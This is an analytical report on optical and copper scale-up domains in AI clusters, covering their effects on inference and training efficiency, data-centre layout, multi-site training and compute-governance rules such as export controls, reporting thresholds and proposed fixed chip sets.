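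Communication can easily become the bottleneck when a model serves users. In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, a simulation of DeepSeek V4 Flash in 192 configurations, communication took 95.6% of the average completion time. Completion times ranged from 0.11 to 2.17 seconds, so a good choice of network and layout could avoid much of the delay.

Vendors' recent marketing also points towards inference. In 2025, Lightmatter used training to argue for optical domains, but in its August 2026 talk, *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, it called inference "the dominant ML workload". It noted that Google processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, while a large training run uses about 30 trillion over three months. This compares all of Google's services with a single model, and each token takes about three times as much computation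 in training, but the gap is still very large.

The talk covers prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt before generating a response. Lightmatter simulated a DeepSeek-style model in a copper domain of 72 GPUs and an optical domain of 1,152 GPUs with four times the bandwidth per GPU. The optical version cut latency by up to 2.2 times for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 2.9 times for 128,000 and 2.3 times for a million. With the short prompts, throughput more than doubled on 72 GPUs, which fit in either domain, so bandwidth explains that gain. With million-token prompts, the optical advantage grew from 1.1 times to 2.3 times as the job spread over more GPUs, which suggests that the larger domain helped too.

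Google's choices are less one-sided, since its largest domain is for TPU 8t, the training chip, rather than TPU 8i. Google evidently sees some value in very large domains for training, at least when most of the traffic runs between neighbouring chips.

The two uses also overlap in reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which a model generates large amounts of text and then learns from the results. Faster generation would shorten this training too. The training simulations from Lightmatter and from Tithi and colleagues do not cover this effect.

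## How would multi-rack domains change clusters and the compute needed at one site?

Optical links would let a builder spread a domain over several ordinary racks instead of packing it into one very dense rack. They would hardly change how much compute a training run needs at one site. For today's models, a multi-rack domain might save a few per cent of the chips a run needs, while moving from the H100 to the B200 saves more than half. Developers can also split a run between sites without larger domains, and some have done so.

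### Eight ordinary racks or one dense one

Copper links require builders to pack chips closely, and NVIDIA's Kyber rack took this furthest. In *GTC 2026 recap*, a set of notes on NVIDIA's developer conference, the supercomputing writer Lockwood (2026) reports that the version shown in 2025 was to draw 600 kilowatts. The 2026 version looked less dense, and Lockwood guesses that it draws closer to 300 kilowatts. That would fit SemiAnalysis's report that NVIDIA has dropped the four-die version of the GPU.

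*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, gives the nominal power of an NVL72 rack as 132 kilowatts. The table compares eight of these racks with one Kyber. Their GPUs are of different generations, so power per rack is a better comparison than power per GPU. The cooling figures assume that water carries away all the heat and warms by 10°C.

| | Eight GB200 NVL72 racks | One Kyber, 2025 design | One Kyber, 2026 design |
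|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 576 | 144 | 144 |
| Total power | 1,056 kW | 600 kW | Perhaps 300 kW |
| Power per rack | 132 kW | 600 kW | Perhaps 300 kW |
| Cooling water per rack | 3 litres a second | 14 litres a second | 7 litres a second |
| Floor positions | 8, plus switch racks | 2 | 1.5 to 2 |

Kyber takes more than one position because much of its power equipment sits in a second cabinet, called a sidecar. Lockwood describes one sidecar with seven power shelves of 110 kilowatts each. With one shelf as a spare, it could supply one 600-kilowatt rack or two 300-kilowatt racks.

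Four Kybers, enough for 576 GPUs, would therefore fill six to eight rack positions. Eight ordinary racks fill eight, but an optical domain also needs space for its second layer of switches. In Polyphe, NVIDIA's Blackwell prototype, these switches occupy two more racks, each holding up to 32 trays with two switch chips per tray. At that density, the 288 upper-layer chips of a full-speed Rubin Ultra NVL576 would fill four and a half racks. With a quarter of the bandwidth between racks, it would need 72 chips, which would fill just over one rack. Including the switch racks, an eight-rack domain would take up 10 to 13 positions.

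The extra floor space should matter little. Huawei planned about six square metres per Atlas 950 cabinet, including aisles, so five more racks would need about 30 square metres. Epoch AI puts the price of one NVL72 at $3 million and the cost of building a data centre at about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment. The building's cost depends largely on power, and spreading the same GPUs over more racks does not increase the power they use.

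Lower rack density mainly widens the choice of buildings. Lockwood writes that some large cloud companies went to extreme lengths to accommodate even the GB200 NVL72, and that a Rubin Ultra sold only in racks of several hundred kilowatts would have found far fewer buyers. Kyber racks also need an 800-volt direct-current supply, while the older Oberon racks run at about 50 volts.

NVIDIA's planned optical domains would use only part of this freedom. In an NVL576, copper still connects each GPU to its first switch, so each group of 72 GPUs has to stay in one liquid-cooled rack. Google and Huawei put fewer chips in each rack, with an average of 32 per rack in a TPU 8t pod and 64 per compute cabinet in the Atlas 950 design. Polyphe may also have fewer GPUs per rack than NVIDIA's description implies. NVIDIA says it has 576 GPUs, but Lockwood, working from a photograph, counts 36 in each of eight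 racks, or 288 in total.

Distance sets a looser limit on layout. A row of ten racks is about seven metres long, so the fibre along it adds at most 35 nanoseconds of delay. Spreading a domain over 100 metres of a hall would add 500 nanoseconds, slightly more than a second layer of switches does.

### The network between domains

With larger domains, the scale-out network has fewer units to connect. The 145 copies of the model in Xu and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 take 18,560 GPUs, which would need 258 NVL72 racks, 33 domains of 576 GPUs or 17 domains of 1,152. Each domain also sends less data over the scale-out network if its copies combine their gradients within the domain first.

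An operator could therefore buy a lower-bandwidth scale-out network to offset some of the cost of the optical domain. By the earlier estimate from SemiAnalysis's figures, each transceiver module per GPU adds about 1.5% to a cluster's cost. A Blackwell NVL576 with a quarter of full bandwidth between its racks needs 4.5 modules per GPU, which would add nearly 7%. Halving a scale-out network with six modules per GPU would save 4.5%, or about two thirds of that added cost. However, the cluster would then be worse at any job whose heavy traffic did not fit inside a domain, and few operators can be sure what jobs they will run in three years.

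Google's Virgo is a scale-out network that joins many large domains. Gupta and Mugazambi describe two layers of switches, each with many ports, that let traffic between any two halves of the network run at full speed. Virgo consists of several parallel networks with separate controls, which should keep a fault in one from stopping the others. Another network, Jupiter, connects the racks to storage and general computing. Virgo can join up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips, in 14 pods.

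The same design works with much smaller domains. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) announced in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Virgo would also connect up to 80,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs in one data centre. These come in NVL72 racks, so the network would join about 1,100 domains instead of 14. Google evidently thinks a very large cluster can work without very large domains.

Some designers are dropping the division between scale-up and scale-out networks. Microsoft's Maia 300, an inference accelerator, uses one Ethernet fabric for both, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Lockwood wonders whether NVIDIA intends to merge its two networks eventually, because an NVLink fabric with two layers of switches already needs much of the same routing software as a scale-out network.

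### Why operators might refuse

At Epoch AI's price, eight NVL72 racks cost $24 million, excluding optics. They draw about 1.6 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. For a large cloud company, which buys racks by the thousand, the main obstacle is having to install, schedule and repair the eight racks as one machine, rather than the price.

Installation delays are expensive because GPUs lose value quickly. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70% to 80% in two years. A 75% fall over two years means the value halves each year, or drops by nearly 6% a month. If seven finished racks had to wait a month for the eighth, the operator would lose about $1.3 million of the domain's value. The operator could avoid the wait by running the finished racks as separate 72-GPU domains until the eighth is ready, but would need software that can change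 the domain's size.

Multi-rack domains make scheduling harder because jobs seldom match the size of a domain. A customer who wants 600 GPUs with no other jobs on their scale-up links would need nine NVL72 racks, leaving 48 GPUs idle, or two NVL576 domains, leaving 552 idle. The operator can avoid this waste by putting several customers in one domain, but Xu and colleagues warn that jobs sharing a domain compete for links, switch buffers and routes, so each may get less bandwidth and less predictable delays. The operator would also have to partition the fabric, limit what each job can send, and keep customers out of one another's memory, whereas much of this separation already exists when each rack is wired as its own domain.

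Repairs already cause trouble in a single rack. Lockwood reports that a technician who pushes a server tray into a GB200 NVL72 too quickly can bend a pin in the cable cartridge, and the operator must then take the whole rack out of service. If each rack in an eight-rack domain were out of service 2% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be working only 85% of the time. The rest of the time, the domain would need to keep running on seven or fewer racks.

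Kyber has some of the same problems without any optics. Its switches sit in six very large trays, so losing one tray probably removes about 17% of the rack's NVLink bandwidth. Lockwood expects spare trays to be very expensive. But NVIDIA says Rubin Ultra can keep working when switches fail, and the fragile pins are now on the replaceable tray instead of in the rack.

Operators will also have a simpler option, because NVIDIA will sell a Rubin rack with 16 separate eight-GPU domains (128 GPUs in all) alongside the 72-GPU version. Lockwood asks whether the largest buyers will prefer a "small but robust" domain to one that is "big and fragile". He has no inside knowledge of their plans, and the eight-GPU version may appeal mainly to customers with smaller models. Still, NVIDIA has already cancelled a two-rack copper domain after cloud companies objected to running it, so an eight-rack domain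 would have to offer them much more in return.

### How many chips does a run need?

For a given training run, chip type and deadline, domain size affects the number of chips needed only through utilisation. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about 14,800 at 50%, a fifth fewer.

A gain of that size would require training to run 25% faster on the same chips. The table shows the effect of other speedups on the same run.

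| Speedup | Utilisation | H100s for a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 18,500 |
| 3%, in line with "a few per cent" for a 576-GPU domain | 41% | 17,900 |
| 20%, NVIDIA's gain from keeping expert groups inside an NVL72 | 48% | 15,400 |
| 25% | 50% | 14,800 |

Faster chips make a much larger difference. Xu and colleagues calculate that 8,125 B200s could complete the same run in 60 days at the same utilisation. They would draw about 22 megawatts in NVL72 racks, including overheads. A further 3% speedup would save less than one megawatt.

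This saving applies only if the developer keeps the training run the same. Companies have generally used better hardware to train larger models, so a more efficient cluster might do more work at the same site.

### Would larger domains allow larger runs?

Faster links could make larger training runs practical, as well as making a given run cheaper. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a three-month run can grow before the chips spend too much time moving data.

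Finishing a larger training run in the same time takes more chips. Each training step processes one batch of text, and beyond the critical batch size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns from the step. To use more chips, the developer therefore has to cut each matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. Halving a piece in all three of its dimensions (two for the weights and one for the tokens) leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data to exchange. As the pieces shrink, the chips eventually spend more time waiting for data than computing.

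Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated clusters of H100s and searched for the fastest way to divide the work. The table shows the largest run, in operations, that kept utilisation above 80% of what one GPU can sustain alone.

| Cluster | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU domains joined by InfiniBand | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
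| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink everywhere and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Extending NVLink to the whole cluster raises the limit 20-fold for dense models and 10-fold for mixture-of-experts models. That is the best case for optical scale-up, but both NVL576 and NVL1152 would fall far short of covering a whole cluster.

The NVL72 may already have delivered much of the gain from larger domains. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the limit set by links between domains grows with the square of the number of GPUs in a domain, if each GPU keeps the same ratio of scale-out bandwidth to arithmetic throughput. Going from 8 GPUs to 72 would raise that limit 81 times, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations. This is higher than the simulated limit with NVLink connecting all GPUs, so links between racks would probably no longer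 be the main constraint, and joining eight racks would add little. The formula is crude, though, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that such estimates may be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

Optics do nothing for latency, which sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 layers, a batch of four million tokens and at least nine microseconds for each multiplication and its communication. The largest possible run then follows step by step:

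- Each layer takes two multiplications forward and two backward, so a training step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion steps, which process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
- Six operations per parameter per token give about 2 × 10³¹ operations in total.

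More chips cannot raise this limit, because the steps must run one after another. A second layer of switches would lower it slightly by adding latency.

Developers may run out of money before either limit matters. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars. In 2025, Epoch AI described a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations as a hundred times larger than Grok 4's training run, then the largest known. By that comparison, the lowest limit for H100s in the table is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run.

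The critical batch size affects the data-movement limit more than the network does. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows faster with the size of the run, as DeepSeek's researchers had reported, the limit for dense models rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations with no change in hardware. Later evidence points towards larger batches. Meta used 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek up to 63 million for V3, and Epoch AI extrapolates from more recent research to 1.1 billion for a very large run. If that is right, the limit is higher than the 2024 analysis suggested, and larger domains are less necessary for reaching it.

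### Splitting a run between sites

A domain that holds a whole copy of the model exchanges only gradients with the rest of the cluster, so this arrangement suits a training run split between distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls such a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates all the sites.

Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres. Lockwood's *multicluster training* describes one copy of the model on each pod of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, with data parallelism between pods. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

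Large domains are convenient for this, but only the site as a whole has to be able to hold a copy of the model. In Epoch AI's plan for a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run, about 51,000 NVL72 racks, divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. At Xu and colleagues' 16 bytes per parameter, one copy would need about 8,000 B200s, or seven NVL1152 domains. Even the smallest site would have 1,530 racks, enough for 13 copies, so only gradients would have to leave it.

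Epoch AI calculated whether the sites could exchange those gradients quickly enough:

- With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds for each.
- At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits. Links of six petabits per second between neighbouring sites would carry them in about 190 milliseconds.
- Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel round the 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

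The exchange would slow training by less than 5% even if computation paused during it. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Larger domains would help slightly here. The smallest site's racks would have about 44 petabits per second of scale-out bandwidth. The site's links to two neighbours would use 12 of that, leaving the rest for all traffic between racks within the site. Moving some of that traffic onto scale-up links would free capacity, but the plan works without it.

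Results are worse on networks with less bandwidth than Epoch AI assumed. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that with existing synchronous methods, GPUs in different regions spent 65.8% of their time on synchronisation. Its network was based on measurements of Microsoft's Azure cloud, whereas Epoch AI assumed new fibre laid for the purpose. Microsoft's own network for linking AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to Lockwood. Even with all of that capacity between two sites, the gradients of Epoch AI's model would take 2.9 seconds to transfer, more than half of each step. Those of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would take only 0.11 seconds.

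Developers can also send less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the accumulated change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a newer version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training in one data centre. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found in simulation that such updates could use 5 bits per value instead of 16 and miss 2% of exchanges with little harm. But Reddy tested this on a network of 22,000 parameters, over three billion times smaller than Epoch AI's model.

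Failures are another reason to split a run, even within one site. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, which train separately. A central program collects their updates and continues without any learner that is late or broken. The researchers simulated chips that each fail once a year, so in a cluster of 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of the cluster's time that went to useful work.

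| Simulated chips | One learner | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 86% |

At the largest size, splitting the run more than doubles the useful work, a much bigger gain than in most simulations of larger domains. Each failure in the simulation removes a whole slice of chips, so larger slices would waste more working chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their model, so their limits for a single tightly coupled run are too optimistic.

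Some developers send more than gradients between sites. *GeoPipe* (2025) trained on 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centres with pipeline parallelism, which also sends layer outputs over the long links. *PowerScale* (2026) describes Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as dividing the model across sites. In such a layout, a site does not have to hold a complete copy of the model.

Google's claims for Virgo also suggest that domain size matters little for multi-site training. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say Virgo can connect more than a million TPUs across several sites, or up to 960,000 GPUs. The totals are nearly the same, although the TPU domains are 133 times as large as the GPU domains. These are design capacities, and Google has not described a single training run of that size.

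### What determines the size of a site?

How much compute a company puts in one place probably depends more on power than on networking. The best location on Epoch AI's list of under-used gas plants had about 800 megawatts to spare. A US request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build for a single customer that might leave.

Companies still prefer a single campus if it can get enough power. Links between sites can fail, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to make individual sites as large as they can, and to split training runs mainly when they need more than ten gigawatts, with each site supplying a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

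Much smaller sites are possible but unattractive. NVIDIA's layout for DeepSeek-V3 puts one copy of the model on 256 GPUs, which fit in four NVL72 racks or less than half of an NVL576, so a site of about one megawatt could hold a copy on either system. Epoch AI sees little benefit in using a thousand or more sites, "except perhaps for concealing them", which would matter for rules that count compute per site. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI judges that training the largest models over the public internet is technically feasible, but doubts that developers using this approach will gather enough chips this decade.

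Domain size has a comparatively small effect on all this. Epoch AI's plan for a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites assumes 30% utilisation. If larger domains made training 25% faster, the same run would need eight gigawatts and four or five fewer sites. A 3% gain would save 0.3 gigawatts, about the capacity of the smallest site.

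## Which compute-governance rules depend on how a cluster is wired?

Few rules now in force depend on a cluster's wiring. The US definitions that mentioned link speed have lapsed, and current laws are mostly based on the total computation of a training run or the performance of each chip. Larger domains matter most for a proposal called the fixed set, which would let chips communicate at high speed only within a predetermined group. In 90 days, a group of eight H100s could perform about 3 × 10²² operations, and a group of 1,152 about 4 × 10²⁴, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

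The table lists the main rules and proposals. RAND is a US research institute. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

| Rule or proposal | Condition on links or location | Condition on size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 100 Gb/s, in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
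| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Over 300 Gb/s | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | Apparently never finalised |
| US chip export limit (2022) | 600 GB/s or more per chip | Performance per chip | Bandwidth test removed in 2023 |
| US export definition of a supercomputer (2022) | Within about 1,180 cubic metres | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 (32-bit) | Kept in the 2023 revision |
| Fixed set (RAND, 2024) | Fast links only inside the set | Chosen by the regulator | Proposal |
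| Draft international agreement (MIRI, 2025) | Same site, over 25 Gb/s between hosts, or joint work | More than 16 H100s' worth | Proposal |

### Clusters defined by link speed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters. Its interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, networked at over 100 Gb/s, with a combined theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. California's legislature used nearly the same link speed and peak in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

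The Commerce Department proposed a revised definition in September 2024, as part of a plan for quarterly reports. The Federal Register text (2024) covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. "Transitively" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them. The department also dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds for models and clusters.

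*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later, and the department does not appear to have taken the proposal further.

Neither definition mentions nodes, racks or scale-up domains. The next table applies the peak of 10²⁰ to domains of four sizes, assuming all are built from B200s. It counts 8-bit operations, at 4,500 TFLOP/s per chip.

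| Chips in the domain | Share of 10²⁰ operations per second |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04% |
| 72 | 0.3% |
| 1,152 | 5% |
| 9,600 | 43% |

No domain in the table would count as a large cluster by itself. The text does not specify a numerical precision, but even at the B200's 4-bit peak, which is twice as high, a domain of 9,600 chips would reach only about 86% of the limit.

In practice, companies join domains with scale-out ports of 400 or 800 Gb/s. Those links are fast enough that a definition based on link speed counts all the domains at a site as one cluster. That cluster reaches 10²⁰ operations per second at about 22,000 B200s, regardless of domain size. The definition still covers optical domains because the links inside them are even faster, at 1.6 Tb/s each way for a TPU 8t.

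The proposed 300 Gb/s rule would be easier to evade with large domains, though. The proposal does not explain whether 300 Gb/s refers to one port or to the combined bandwidth of all the links between two groups of machines. If it refers to one port, a company could connect its domains through 200 Gb/s ports and argue that each domain was a separate cluster.

The earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 405B show how much time this would take. In domains of eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 28 GB of pipeline and gradient traffic over the scale-out network per step. A 200 Gb/s port takes 1.1 seconds to carry that, or 18% of a 6.2-second step. In domains of 1,152 GPUs, each GPU sends about 2 GB to other domains, which takes 0.08 seconds, or just over 1% of the step. A regulator could prevent this by adding up all the bandwidth between groups.

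### Laws that count total computation or power

Laws that count the operations in a training run do not depend on link speed, so a run counts the same on eight-GPU servers as on a TPU pod. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No law passed in 2026 appears to define a cluster by its wiring.

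In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

Some definitions use a site's power or purpose rather than its wiring. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers facilities that add more than 100 megawatts of load for AI work. One hundred megawatts can power about 37,000 B200s in NVL72 racks, including overheads. The order speeds up construction permits and does not restrict training.

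A January 2025 executive order defined a "frontier AI data center" by whether it could develop a model near the state of the art within a reasonable time, according to Winston & Strawn's *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure*. Larger domains might raise utilisation enough to bring slightly smaller sites within that definition. But President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

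Wiring can still matter for checking compliance with a limit on total computation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a developer could report some of its chips' activity and conceal the rest. An inspector who knows which chips were connected can check whether the report is complete.

### Is a node a server, a rack or a whole domain?

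*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft agreement, is much stricter than any existing law. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Governments would also have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

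A covered cluster is any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which is 15,824 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 1,280 GB. Chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are "physically co-located".
- The total bandwidth between "distinct hosts/chassis" exceeds 25 Gb/s.
- Their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

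It is unclear what counts as a "host" or "chassis" in a large scale-up domain. Each of the 18 GPU trays in an NVL72 has its own host processors, so NVLink traffic between trays could count as traffic between hosts. If an inspector treated the whole rack as one chassis, that traffic would be internal. The same question applies to an optical domain that spans eight racks.

The ambiguity matters little here, because chips at the same site count together. Scher and colleagues list the NVL72 and CloudMatrix384 as covered clusters, along with three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building. The bandwidth condition also closes the loophole in the Commerce proposal, because it applies to the combined bandwidth of all links, and a single 200 Gb/s port has eight times the threshold bandwidth.

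Domain size hardly affects who the draft covers. Eight H100s would be exempt, but eight B200s exceed both limits, with 1,536 GB of memory and the computing capacity of 18 H100s. Domains of 72, 1,152 and 9,600 chips are far above the limits.

A definition that exempted traffic "within a node" would be much weaker. If regulators defined a node as one scale-up domain, the exemption would grow from eight chips to 72 and then to 1,152 as vendors released new products, without any change in the law.

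### Does a fast link have to be short?

US export controls define a supercomputer partly by its volume. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a system counts if it provides at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres, or roughly the volume of 400 racks). A petaflop is 1,000 TFLOP/s.

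The definition assumes that a powerful machine's chips sit close together, and optical links weaken that assumption. A B200 delivers about 80 TFLOP/s of 32-bit performance, so it takes 2,500 of them to reach 200 petaflops. A cluster of 1,152 would therefore fall short, while one of 9,600 would qualify. The 2,500 chips fit in 35 NVL72 racks, and a builder would have to spread them out to about six per rack to avoid the definition. Fibre would allow this, but the extra floor space and links would be wasteful. The definition's volume is large enough to cover any sensible layout, including a TPU-sized pod spread over 300 racks.

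The chip limit in the same rules did not depend on distance. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives it as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more to chips other than volatile memory. The control applied only to chips that also exceeded a performance limit. The transfer rate included both copper and optical links, so a B200's 1.8 TB/s would have been three times the limit, whatever the size of its domain.

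But the limit did not restrict how many chips a buyer could connect. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had NVLink bandwidth reduced to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s each way. At that speed, the tensor-parallel traffic in Meta's layout for Llama would take 1.2 seconds per step instead of 0.5, lengthening the step by about 11%. DeepSeek avoided most of that slowdown by not using tensor parallelism when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

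The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) removed the bandwidth test and relied on the performance of each chip, in total and per unit of area. The government later restored a narrower bandwidth test. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Later that year, the government agreed to license H20 sales.

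### Does performance per chip measure a system?

Limits on each chip's performance may not restrict what many weaker chips can do together. NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits, with about 148 TFLOP/s of 16-bit performance, less than a fifteenth of a B200's. A domain of 1,152 H20s would have a peak performance of about 170 petaflops, slightly more than the 162 petaflops of 72 B200s. Nobody sells such a domain, and H20s usually come in eight-GPU servers.

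Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips optically, is the nearest real example. Each chip performs roughly 750 to 800 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about a third as much as a B200. Together they reach about 300 petaflops, nearly twice as much as 72 B200s.

Export controls on individual chips can still raise an opponent's costs, even if they do not cap the size of its systems. SemiAnalysis has estimated that CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, roughly four times as much as an NVL72, and Huawei has to make more than five times as many chips for it. The comparison between the two systems also uses peak performance, which does not measure how well the chips work together in training.

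A rule meant to measure systems should add up their chips. MIRI's draft does this, and by its measure CloudMatrix384 is equivalent to about 300 H100s. The Commerce proposal also used a cluster-wide total.

### How much could a fixed set compute?

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorises each chip to communicate at high speed only with the others in the pod. Links outside the pod are very slow. The chips check for altered firmware or added chips, and stop working if they find either.

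An alternative is an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. A regulator sets the cap and can raise it for an approved user.

Both ideas remain proposals. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests allowing chips to be exported only if they are sold in fixed sets. The US security think tank CNAS (2024) recommended exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

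The amount of computation that a fixed set allows is easy to work out:

computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, it performs about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Each H100 figure in the table is this number multiplied by the number of chips in the set. The B200 figures are calculated the same way, using a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.

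| Chips in the set | H100s, 90 days | B200s, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 × 10²² | 7.0 × 10²² |
| 72 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 1,152 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 9,600 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double these numbers. Eight H100s would pass MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations within a month, but would need eight years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A set of 1,152 H100s would reach the banned level in 20 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,152 H100s could complete in about two months. The same number of B200s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in 90 days.

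A fixed set therefore prevents large training runs only if it is small, but companies want large domains for running models as well as for training them. Google's TPU 8i pods, for example, have 1,152 chips. A regulator who allowed sets of that size for running models would also allow a DeepSeek-sized training run inside each one. The problem predates optical domains, since 72 B200s linked by copper could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than five months.

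Optical links also make it harder to fix the set of chips in a domain. An inspector can see and seal a single rack, but a domain of 1,152 chips may fill eight or more racks, connected by fibres that a technician can move. An optical circuit switch can also change which chips belong together without anyone touching a cable. The limit would therefore have to depend on the chips' own cryptographic checks.

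Those checks would need regular updates to the list of permitted chips as failed chips are replaced. If 0.1% of chips are out of service at any time, a set of 1,152 has about one such chip. O'Gara and colleagues consider replacement a particular challenge for fixed sets, and leave open whether the list can be updated securely. The adjustable cap suits large domains better because it does not tie a chip to particular neighbours.

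They also describe ways around the limits. A company could train a separate copy of a model in each pod and tamper with only a few devices, which would carry averaged gradients between the pods. It could also route data through the host processors, though this would be slower. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets would offer only modest, short-term benefits. It cites DeepMind research that cut the communication needed for distributed training about a hundredfold, and warns that a developer could split a training run into pieces that each obey the limit.

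US lawmakers may also resist enforcement through chips that shut down automatically after suspected tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft bill on data-centre chip security that would prohibit features able to disable a chip without due process. Automatic shutdown might violate that rule.

### Can traffic between nodes reveal training?

A related proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would group chips into pods of 128, with fast links within each pod and only 1 Mb/s between pods. The slow links are meant to prevent training while allowing inference. Inspectors and cameras would check the network equipment without seeing the model or the data.

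The idea depends on a large difference in traffic, which they calculate for Llama 3.1 405B:

- The model's gradients come to about 812 GB. If each pod sends them after every 6.2-second step, it needs 131 GB/s in each direction.
- The same pod could read about 40,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At 17 bits per token, that is only 85 KB/s.
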